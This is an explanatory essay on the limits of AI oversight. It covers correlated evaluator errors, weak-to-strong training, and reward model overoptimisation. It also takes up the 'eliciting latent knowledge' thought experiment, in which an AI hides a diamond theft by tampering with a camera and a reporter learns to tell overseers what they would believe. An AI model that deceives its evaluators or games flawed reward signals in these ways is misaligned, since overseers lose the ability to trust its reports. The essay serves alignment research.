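If two evaluators have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, they falsely agree on 0.5% of cases. False agreement rises to 5% if the first evaluator makes every mistake that the second makes. The correlation between their errors is then 0.69, the highest possible with these error rates. Correlation can therefore increase false agreement tenfold without changing either evaluator's accuracy.

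Language models share many of their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on the other, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Part of the excess may arise because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but evaluators that choose the same wrong answer for this reason still share an error. Pairs from the same company agreed on mistakes more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where they knew it, architecture.

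Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. The second case applies when a weak evaluator grades a strong model.

Zietsman (2026) ran a small test in which four AI code reviewers, built on models from three developers, looked for planted bugs. All four missed a violation of a medical coding rule in each of five attempts. On a function that swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft, three reviewers failed every time and the fourth succeeded every time. A model from a different developer can catch a bug that another model misses for lack of knowledge, but only if it has that knowledge itself.

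### Similar supervisors and students

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured the similarity of two models by how much more often they give the same answer than independent models of the same accuracy would. Among 130 models, the more capable ones were more alike in their mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored higher, with 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. All nine judges still favored similar models after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

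They then tested weak-to-strong training itself on 15 language tasks, with four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion. The students started at 75.1% accuracy, below the supervisors' 79.2%, because only the supervisors had been trained on the tasks. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the students' accuracy to 82.5%, and training on true labels would have raised it to 86.3%.

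Students improved more when their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it fell to −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student. They did not vary similarity experimentally, so the remaining correlation may have another cause.

A second comparison supports Goel and colleagues' explanation that supervisors can teach students things the students do not know. It covered test questions that the supervisor got right but a student trained on true labels got wrong. Students trained on the supervisor's labels answered 42% of these correctly. A supervisor that shares all of its student's gaps could not provide that benefit, however many labels it produced.

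### Contradictions as evidence of shared error

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without true labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, so exactly one is true, and ask both evaluators about each claim separately. For example, an evaluator that agrees that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72 must be wrong about one of them. If two evaluators both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. The share of pairs where this happens is the consistency floor, a guaranteed minimum for the rate of false agreement. The rule that exactly one claim is true supplies the outside information, so the method does not conflict with the proof by Afrin and Shihab.

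Suppose two evaluators judge 100 such pairs. Both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true claim as well. The guaranteed minimum is then 6%, while the real rate of shared errors is 10%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one evaluator rejects the true claim, so its answer is consistent and can't be distinguished from a correct one without labels. Gorbett and colleagues proved that no higher minimum is possible without labels or further assumptions. The only guaranteed maximum is the rate at which both evaluators accept a common claim, which is usually far too high to be useful.

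They tested 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets. They took verdicts from each model's output, using the probability it gave to "Yes", and from linear probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity. They could build pairs of opposite claims from four of the datasets.

On those four, the floor detected 71 to 98% of the false agreement between outputs, partly because the models answered "Yes" too often, which produces many contradictions. After a correction for this bias, the floor detected 30 to 78%. For probes, it detected 5 to 77%. An evaluator trained to be consistent seldom contradicts itself, so a low floor may mean either that the evaluators share few errors or that the errors they share are consistent.

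To find the individual mistakes, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on claims that both probes had accepted. Given one false claim and one true claim from this group, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time with one type of probe, but only about 64% on kinds of data not seen in training. Information from the second model did not help. The best results, about 90%, came from a more accurate type of probe trained only to tell true claims from false ones.

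### Accuracy or independence

Organisations often choose a judge from a different developer, hoping it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues found that, across all 498 combinations of model pair and dataset, errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.26 between families and 0.36 within them. But false agreement with that probe was only slightly lower between families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%), and with the other type of probe it was slightly higher between families.

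Two of the five families contained only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average. Because they could appear only in mixed pairs, they made mixing look worse than it is. Without them, false agreement with the first type of probe was 8.9% for mixed pairs and 9.8% for same-family pairs. With the second type, it was 8.4% for both. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of family matters little compared with the choice of models.

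Replacing an evaluator with a more independent one may not reduce false agreement if the new evaluator makes more errors. Two evaluators that each accept 10% of wrong answers, with a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, will both accept a given wrong answer 4.2% of the time. Replacing one with an evaluator that accepts 15% of wrong answers, with a correlation of 0.26, changes that rate to 4.3%.

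Probes also do better than outputs because they are more accurate. When both gave "true" verdicts at the same overall rate, false agreement was 13.3% for outputs and 9.1% for probes. Most of that difference came from the part that independent errors would produce, which was 9.3% for outputs and 5.4% for probes. The part due to correlation was nearly the same, at 4.0% and 3.7%. The comparison favours the probes because they learned from true labels and the outputs did not.

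Chen's results on voting support the same conclusion. Across all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard test, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. Diversity did help when the models were about equally accurate, with three different models beating three samples from the single best model by about 2.7 points.

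These findings come from evaluators that make many mistakes. The balance shifts as evaluators improve. The formula shows this for two equally accurate evaluators with a correlation of 0.3.

| Wrong answers each accepts | Both accept, if independent | Both accept, at ρ = 0.3 | Share due to correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 23% | 31% |
| 20% | 4% | 8.8% | 55% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.7% | 85% |
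| 1% | 0.01% | 0.31% | 97% |

The probes that Gorbett and colleagues tested had average error rates of roughly 20%, and at that rate accuracy and independence matter about equally. When evaluators are right 99% of the time, nearly all false agreement comes from correlation. Correlation also accounts for more of the false agreement in larger panels. Nine independent judges with the same error rates as Kohli's, about 32%, would all be wrong on roughly 0.004% of questions, but Kohli's judges were all wrong on 5.1%.

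In a pair of weak evaluators, a more accurate partner can therefore help as much as a more independent one. But accuracy is hard to achieve when the answers are beyond the evaluators' ability, and the findings of Kim and of Goel suggest that more accurate models will also share more of their mistakes.

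## Which supervisor errors a stronger model learns

Even an error that every evaluator shares does harm only if the student learns it. A fully flexible student with unlimited labels would reproduce its supervisor's systematic errors, but real students often do better. They tend to learn only the errors that they can represent and fit easily. Two supervisors with the same accuracy can therefore produce very different students.

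### How much of the gap a student recovers

Burns and colleagues measured this in three steps. They trained a small model on true labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on true labels, to find the ceiling on its performance. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

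where each term is an accuracy. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as it would have done with true labels.

In one test, AlexNet, an old image network, labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. A classifier built on a stronger network reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true ones. AlexNet's labels therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's accuracy and the classifier's accuracy with true labels, a PGR of 42%. The stronger network had learned from unlabelled images, so it had not already seen the right answers.

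The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute differed by a factor of up to ten million.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, and up to 40% or more when the two models were close in size |
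| Predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT's answers | Usually about 10%, and almost never more than 20% |

The preference task is the closest to real oversight, and it had the worst results. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024), one of the study's researchers, called these results some evidence that RLHF will not scale to models smarter than their evaluators. He added that this is an argument by analogy, since people differ from small models.

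### Signs that students copy mistakes

With ordinary training, students often agreed with their supervisor on more questions than the supervisor got right. On yes/no questions, this can only happen if they share some mistakes. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time and the student agrees with it 75% of the time, they must both be wrong on at least 15% of questions. Some of these shared mistakes would occur without copying, because some questions are hard for both models.

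Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to imitate those mistakes. This is evidence against the idea that a stronger student always reproduces systematic errors more exactly.

Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a "confidence loss" to the training objective, which reinforces the student's own predictions even when they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few of the most successful cases, the student's predictions matched the correct answers more often than they matched the labels it was trained on.

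The method relies on the student's predictions being more accurate than the supervisor's. It made results slightly worse for the smaller students and did not help on every task. Several standard defences against noisy labels, including a loss function designed to tolerate wrong labels, did not help. Adding random noise to the supervisor's labels made them harder to imitate early in training but did not improve the final student.

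### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Burns and colleagues tested whether the pattern of mistakes matters, first by building supervisors that a student could imitate perfectly. Each supervisor was a simple classifier that used only some of the internal features a language model computed for a set of science questions. The students could use more of these features. The supervisors learned from 10,000 true labels and then labelled 13,000 further questions.

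Students of these supervisors were hardly better than the supervisors themselves. When the researchers instead flipped true labels at random to match the supervisors' accuracy exactly, the students became much more accurate than their labels. In a third version, the researchers added random flips to the labels of one imitable supervisor. The student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy, removing the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

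In a second experiment, Burns and colleagues used full language models on several of the language tasks. For each task, they prepared six sets of labels with the same error rate. One set came from a real weak model, and they made the other five by flipping some of the true labels.

| Label set | Which labels are wrong | What would predict the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | Those that a small model gets wrong | The small model's limitations |
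| Random | A random selection | Nothing |
| Longest | Those on the longest questions | Length |
| Shortest | Those on the shortest questions | Length |
| Least confident | Those where a strong model trained on true labels is least sure | The strong model's doubt |
| Confidently correct | Those where that strong model is right and most sure | The strong model's confidence |

The PGR would be 0 for a student that learned the length rule perfectly, since it would be exactly as inaccurate as its labels, and 1 for a student that ignored every random flip and learned the task. The actual students' results varied widely between the six sets, and students trained on labels with random errors generalised well. Burns and colleagues warn against reading much into that success, because the mistakes people make when supervising a stronger model will not be random.

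The students also learned the errors at different speeds. When trained on a weak model's labels, they often improved at first and later began to learn its mistakes. They learned errors on the longest questions much faster. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training. These results agree with the robustness to random noise that Rolnick and colleagues found, and they show why it does not carry over to errors that follow a simple rule.

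### Stopping before the errors

If a student learns the task before it learns its supervisor's mistakes, a developer can stop training in between. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once. The extra labels lowered its accuracy by teaching it the supervisor's mistakes. Memorising repeated examples can't explain the fall, because the student had not yet seen any example twice.

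A small linear model shows when stopping helps. Suppose the truth depends on one feature with a weight of 1, and the supervisor adds an error with a weight of 0.5 on an unrelated feature, such as length. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights in small steps. If it starts from zero, then after time t the student has learned a share 1 − e^(−λt) of each weight, where λ is the speed at which it learns that feature. With λ = 1 for the true feature, the student's average squared error is

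e^(−2t) + 0.25(1 − e^(−λt))²

where λ now refers to the feature behind the supervisor's error.

| Training time | Error learned ten times more slowly than the truth | Error learned ten times faster than the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Stopping training at the right time removes more than 90% of the damage if the student learns the error slowly, but none of it if the student learns the error quickly. The final student is the same in both columns.

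It is difficult to tell when to stop training without true labels. Burns and colleagues estimated that stopping at the best point, chosen with true labels, would raise PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks. When they chose the stopping point by agreement with the weak labels instead, they lost about 10 of those 15 points. The confidence loss made precise timing less important, and when they used it, choosing the stopping point with weak labels instead of true ones lowered PGR by only about 5 points.

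In theory, the gain from stopping training at the right time can be large. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies simple two-layer networks in which the student is wider than the supervisor. In the best case, the student's error is proportional to the square of the supervisor's, so halving the supervisor's error would cut the student's to a quarter. With other stopping times or more complicated targets, the improvement can be smaller or disappear.

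### Errors that a student cannot represent

A student may also fail to learn a supervisor's error because it can't fit that error without getting other cases wrong. But some students can fit the supervisor's labels exactly, as in an example from *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024). Two crude rules give a positive label to texts that contain "incredible", a negative label to texts that contain "horrible", and no label to the rest. A student that treats a text as a bag of separate words can reproduce these rules exactly by putting all its weight on those two words, but it is then useless on every text that contains neither.

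A student that works with the meaning of whole sentences is less free to copy a wrong label. It represents "an incredible waste of time" much as it represents many negative reviews, so calling that phrase positive would mean calling some of those reviews positive too. Lang and colleagues proved that students improve on their labels when wrongly labelled cases have enough correctly labelled neighbours, meaning similar cases, and the student usually treats neighbours alike. An evaluator who misjudges a whole recognisable type of answer breaks the first condition, because the neighbours are wrongly labelled too.

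For numerical scores, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, related the improvement to the "misfit", the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the labels that trained it. They proved that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where each error is the average squared distance from the truth. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3.

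The proof treats each set of predictions as a point in space. Training finds the point closest to the supervisor's labels among those the student can produce. Suppose the student can also produce the truth, and can produce any weighted average of two points it can produce. Then the lines from the trained student's point to the labels and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the student's squared error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, which is the squared distance between the student's predictions and the labels. In experiments, the actual improvement was close to the misfit.

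In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the result to classification and replaced the condition on blends with a weaker one, though this adds an error term. But the assumption that the student can represent the truth is strong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) points out that theories which assume it often don't explain why weak-to-strong generalization usually needs a larger student.

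Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, do without this assumption and give an exact formula. It applies to a student that combines a fixed set of features by least squares, with unlimited labels:

student's error = floor + inherited error

The student's error consists of a floor and an inherited error. The floor is the part of the truth that the student's features can't express, so it would remain even with perfect labels. The inherited error is the part of the supervisor's error that those features can express. The student doesn't learn the rest of the supervisor's error, just as it doesn't learn random noise.

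Suppose a stronger student gains a new feature, scaled to variance 1 and uncorrelated with the others. If the truth depends on this feature with weight a and the supervisor's error depends on it with weight c, then by the formula the floor falls by a² and the inherited error rises by c². The new feature therefore helps only if the truth depends on it more strongly than the error does.

For the grader who gives half a point for each standard deviation of length, a is 0 and c is 0.5, so a student that learns to measure length gets worse by 0.25. For the evaluator whose scores leave out a program's security, a is 1 and c is −1, so a student that learns to detect security flaws gets neither better nor worse at predicting quality. A stronger student can therefore get better, get worse or stay the same under the same supervisor.

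### Choosing a supervisor without true labels

If only part of a supervisor's error reaches the student, accuracy is an unreliable guide to which supervisor to use. In an example from Li and Cai, supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers would result if, for example, the student had a minimum error of 2 and the supervisor's error had two parts, of size 4 and 1. A student that can express only the smaller part has an error of 2 + 1 = 3. A student that can express only the larger part has an error of 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than its supervisor's.

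A developer can't tell from the labels which situation they are in. Li and Cai prove this with three independent features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. One supervisor gives the score 2u + z + v, and the other gives −2u + z − v. The truth is ½u + v in world 1 and −(½u + v) in world 2.

| Average squared error | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
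| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

A developer without true labels would see the same scores in both worlds and could train the same students. But the student trained on supervisor 1's labels is worse than supervisor 1 by 1 in world 1 and better by 3 in world 2. The misfit is 1 in both worlds, which would guarantee an improvement of at least 1 if the student could represent the truth.

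The best weight on supervisor 1's labels, when mixed with supervisor 2's, also changes from 5/8 to 3/8. The safest choice is equal weights, which in either world makes the student's error 0.25 higher than that world's best mixture would. The ambiguity has the same source as the one Afrin and Shihab found in panels of evaluators.

In this example, one exact gold label would reveal which world is the real one. In general, gold labels are noisy and there are many possible truths, so more are necessary. Li and Cai proved that choosing weights for m supervisors with n gold labels costs, on average, at most

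v²(m − 1)/n

where the cost is the student's error above that of the best mixture, and v² is an upper limit on the average squared gold label for any kind of case. With five supervisors, a limit of 1 and 400 gold labels, the cost is at most 0.01. The number of supervisors matters, but the number of features the student uses does not. Li and Cai also proved that no method can do better in the worst case than a cost that shrinks at the same rate. Knowing exactly how each supervisor learned from the truth can reduce the cost further, because it rules out some of the possible truths.

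Deciding whether a student will beat its supervisor is a separate problem. The number of gold labels needed grows with the inverse square of the performance gap between them, so halving the gap requires about four times as many labels.

Weighting supervisors by their accuracy can nearly discard the best teacher. This can happen when a supervisor makes large errors that the student can't express and almost none that it can. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions, and 0.34 when they had more structure. All the experiments were synthetic, so how often this happens with real supervisors is unknown. But Goel and colleagues found that students gain more from supervisors unlike themselves, which also suggests that a supervisor's value depends on more than its accuracy.

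All these results assume squared error and a linear student. Linear here means that training on a blend of two supervisors' labels gives the same blend of the students that each supervisor's labels would have produced alone. This holds for a simple model on top of fixed features, and for gradient descent from zero with a stopping time chosen in advance. It fails if the developer tunes training separately for each set of labels, or if training changes the features, as it normally does in a language model.

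Linearity also excludes some ways that students correct mistakes. If two supervisors disagree, a linear student averages what they teach it and can't learn to rely on one for mathematics and the other for law. The theory also doesn't cover the confidence loss, which makes a label's effect depend on what the student already predicts. A real student might therefore filter out more error than the formula allows. It might also filter out less, because training can create new features that fit the supervisor's errors.

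### When the mix of cases changes

A supervisor's errors can also become more harmful when the mix of cases it labels differs from the mix it learned on. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies features that usually accompany the right answer without determining it. For instance, photographs of cows usually show pasture, and those of camels desert. A weak model may rely on the background and so misjudge the minority of animals in unusual places.

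In their theory, the supervisor learns from true labels on data with a certain share of minority cases, then labels new data where that share may be different. If the two shares are equal, a student with enough labels always beats its supervisor. If they differ, the student may not beat its supervisor even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the squared difference between the shares grows. A change from 10% to 50% makes that squared difference 16 times as large as a change from 10% to 20%.

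This happens because the supervisor makes two kinds of error, one in how it judges the animal and one in how it uses the background. These errors partly cancel over the mix of animals and backgrounds it learned on, but they cancel less over a different mix, and the student learns the errors that remain. This matters for oversight because evaluators often learn from ordinary answers and then have to judge unusual ones.

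Liu and colleagues confirmed the pattern on image benchmarks and found a partial remedy. They trained the student a second time, using only the cases where it was most confident after the first round and a loss function less sensitive to wrong labels. This gave consistent gains across ten pairs of supervisor and student, especially when the two mixes were very different, and did not require anyone to identify the minority cases. Burns and colleagues had seen no benefit from the same type of loss function on its own, so the gains may come from selecting confident cases.

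### The human simulator

Language models may be able to represent almost any mistake that a person makes, because they learned from text that people wrote. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. One model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge whether the predicted footage looks good. People would approve a plan that steals the diamond and tampers with the camera to hide the theft. But the model must represent the tampering in some form to predict the footage.

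The developers therefore use people's answers as labels to train a "reporter", an addition to the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues contrast two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" converts the model's own picture of events into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage.

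The two reporters, the human simulator and the translator, give the same answers when people are right, but the simulator fits the labels better when people are wrong. If people misjudge 2% of the training cases, a perfect translator has a training error of 2% and a perfect simulator has none, so more labels of the same kind favor the simulator further. In terms of measurement error, the simulator has learned the expected label, including its systematic error, while the translator has learned the true value.

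Removing the mistakes from the training labels does not ensure that the model learns the honest reporter. If developers train only on cases that people can judge with certainty, the labels do not favour the honest reporter over the other, because both have the same training error and differ only on the cases where people need help.

Burns and colleagues tested this kind of generalisation from easy cases to hard ones by training models on up to 50,000 easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. The models improved on average and on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, or slightly worse. In preliminary tests on language tasks, training on the easiest 30% or 50% of questions, as ranked by GPT-4, worked much better. Neither experiment gave the models a human evaluator to simulate, so they test whether skill, rather than honesty, carries over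 to harder cases.

### Whether the truth is easier to learn

The usual reply to the human simulator argument is that reporting the truth may be simpler to learn than simulating a human. A simulator has to represent in full how people reason, while a translator only has to find where the model already stores the facts. Training methods that favour simple solutions, including early stopping, would then favour the translator.

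Christiano and colleagues answer that the complexity of a human simulator depends on the human, so it stays fixed as AI models grow. Translation gets more complex as the model's concepts move further from ours, with no obvious limit. If a model represented a room as a collection of atoms, translating that into the number of people in the room would be complicated. For a large enough model, simulating the human could be simpler than translating.

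Another reply is to penalise the reporter for computation, because the simulator has to work out what a human would conclude, while the translator can look up what the model has already computed. Christiano and colleagues consider this more promising but describe a way it could fail. Suppose a thief disables the camera first and decides later whether to take the diamond. The model can predict that no person will notice a theft before predicting whether one takes place. A reporter penalised for computation could learn to stop there and report that the diamond is safe.

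The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary with the model's internal state, since a translator's answers should vary with it. A simulator could pass this test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would find plausible.

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they can conceive of a way it could fail. Their examples don't show that such failures are likely. They consider it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly.

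The experiments of Burns and colleagues give each side some support. The early rise in accuracy under a weak model's labels suggests that students often find the truth easier to learn than the mistakes. A simple classifier trained with true labels on the original model's features was 72% accurate on average. When the model had first trained on weak labels, this kind of classifier reached 78%, compared with 82% for a model fully trained on true labels. Training on flawed labels therefore made the truth easier to read from the student's features, even though the student's answers still copied some of the flaws.

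The advantage disappeared when the supervisor was easy to imitate. Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question that began "I think this is" and gave the supervisor's verdict, correct or incorrect. A student could then fit its labels by repeating the verdict. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 80% to 4.6%, although PGR was much higher on a few tasks.

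A model that can predict a real evaluator's verdicts has a shortcut similar to having those verdicts written into the question. There was no particular reason for the students in the main experiments to have learned what errors smaller models make, but models trained on a large share of human writing have learned a great deal about the errors people make. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic for this reason.

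## What happens when a model is optimised against a flawed evaluator

A student that imitates its supervisor can at worst learn the supervisor's errors. Optimisation adds another problem because it searches for answers that score well. An answer can score well either because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, so overrated answers are more common among the selected answers than among answers in general, even if the evaluator's errors average to zero.

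The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-K selection. A model writes K answers to a prompt, an evaluator scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the model itself over many rounds.

### Errors that selection can exploit

As in pairwise comparisons, an error that adds the same amount to every answer's score cancels out. Only errors that differ between answers to the same prompt can change the winner.

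A grader's momentary lapses can affect which answer is chosen, but they vary between scorings, so a developer can reduce their effect by scoring each answer several times and averaging. Averaging does not remove an error that is a fixed property of the answer, because it recurs in every scoring. Examples include a bias towards long answers and noise that a reward model has memorised from its training labels. A search through many answers can find the ones where these errors are largest.

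Suppose that a model writes 100 answers whose quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A perfect evaluator would choose an answer with an expected quality of 2.51. Now add a normal error with variance v, independent of quality, to each score. The scores have a variance of 1 + v, so the highest one averages 2.51√(1 + v). Quality supplies a share 1/(1 + v) of that variance, and it makes up the same share of the winning score on average. The winner's expected quality is therefore

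2.51/√(1 + v)

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes this as optimisation being divided between quality and noise in proportion to their variances. The table applies the formula to judges whose individual errors have variance 1, with v calculated from the earlier formula for a panel's average.

| Evaluator | v | Winner's expected quality | Expected overrating |
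|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 16 independent judges | 0.06 | 2.43 | 0.15 |
| 16 judges, correlation 0.5 | 0.53 | 2.03 | 1.08 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.05 | 1.02 |
| Perfect evaluator | 0 | 2.51 | 0 |

With 16 correlated judges, the winning answer scores 3.10 but has a true quality of only 2.03 on average, and adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise that quality above 2.05. The first two rows also apply to one judge who scores each answer 16 times. Averaging those scores raises the winner's expected quality from 1.77 to 2.43 if the judge's errors change each time, but leaves it at 1.77 if the errors are fixed.

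A fixed bias can still do less harm than noise. Suppose a judge has no noise but adds half a point for each standard deviation of length, where length is unrelated to quality. Then v is 0.25, and the winner has an expected quality of 2.24 and is 1.12 standard deviations longer than average. With a single noisy scoring per answer, the winner's expected quality is only 1.77. But once the developer averages more than four noisy scorings per answer, the length bias lowers quality more than the noise does.

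Here too, noise does more damage when the grader compresses differences in quality. If a grader halves every difference while its noise variance stays at 1, the winner's expected quality falls from 1.77 to 1.12.

### How much quality a search can lose

Afrin and Shihab proved limits on the damage that do not require normal errors. They assume that, for each prompt, the panel's errors average to zero over the answers the model might write, apart from a constant offset, and that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. The errors on different answers may be related. The winner's expected overrating is then at most the offset plus

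√(2v log K)

and the expected quality lost, compared with the best of the K answers, is at most twice this term. The offset drops out of the second limit. The proof is short: the winner scored at least as high as the best answer, so the quality lost cannot exceed the winner's error minus the best answer's error, which is at most the gap between the largest and smallest errors among the K.

The limits grow slowly with the number of answers searched. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises them by only 41%, the same as doubling v. They also hold when earlier scores guide what is tried next, but only if the conditions on the errors remain true given all the earlier answers and scores. Training that steers a model towards an evaluator's weak points can break those conditions.

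The guarantee is loose. In the example with one judge and 100 answers, it allows a loss of up to 6.1, which is more than the gain from perfect selection, while the actual expected loss is 0.73. The guarantee was also loose in Afrin and Shihab's simulations, which covered 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and K, with up to 8 judges and 32 answers. Every limit held, but average overrating never exceeded 56% of its limit, and average lost quality never exceeded 12% of its limit.

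They then tested panels of real reward models on answers from two small language models, each of which wrote 32 answers per prompt. Going from one judge to four cut the overrating of the winning answer from 1.19 to 0.80 for one model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss in quality shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. These figures are approximate, because another reward model, from outside the panel, stood in for true quality, and the comparison did not separate the effect of the number of judges from the effect of which judges were used.

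A second test avoided both problems by using school mathematics questions with known answers and trying all 31 panels, of any size, that can be formed from five judges. The full panel chose a correct answer for 10% of the questions, 2.8 percentage points more than single judges did on average. At least one of the 32 candidate answers was correct for about 37% of the questions, so the panel missed most of the available gain. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores reliably beat the plain average.

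Afrin and Shihab measured quality with two separate reward models, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A study that measures lost quality with one of them could therefore reach a different result with the other.

### When more search makes answers worse

In the worked example, noise reduces the gain from a search, but a larger K always helps. A single judge needs about 3,000 answers to match the result a perfect evaluator gets from 100. Experiments with learned reward models, however, show that more optimisation can reduce quality.

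In the classic demonstration, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and measured the results with the gold one. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller reward model kept rising, a pattern called overoptimisation.

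For best-of-K selection, the gold score followed the curve

d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the divergence between the model's original and optimised outputs, and α and β depend on the reward model. The divergence is log K − (K − 1)/K, so d is 1.9 for 100 answers and 3.2 for 60,000. The gain peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance it is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

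Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. A larger language model did not exploit the reward model more. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence with a 6-billion-parameter language model as with a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and the gap between the two reward models' scores was nearly the same. This is mild evidence against the fear that stronger students are better at exploiting evaluators, but it comes from only two sizes of old and fairly weak models.

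This decline came from what the smaller reward models failed to learn, not from mistakes in the labels. The gold model always marked the answer it scored higher as better, so the labels had no noise or bias relative to the standard. Human evaluators would add errors of their own, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

The main explanation for the decline in true quality is that optimisation produces answers unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may learn that more length is always good. That rule works until a model starts writing answers much longer than any in the data. Independent normal noise cannot explain the decline, since it would make true quality rise whenever the score does.

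Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits language models trained directly on preferences, with GPT-4's comparisons as the measure of quality.

### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors can also stop or reverse the gain. An extreme score is evidence of quality only if a large error is much less likely than a slightly smaller one. Suppose good answers are worth 1 and bad ones 0, so a bad answer needs an error one point larger to get the same score. The table shows how many times as likely a good answer is as a bad one to get each score. It covers normal errors, Laplace errors, which have thicker tails, and Student's t errors with three degrees of freedom, which have heavier tails still, all with a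 scale of 1.

| Score | Normal | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 33 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 13,000 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 290 million | 2.7 | 1.2 |

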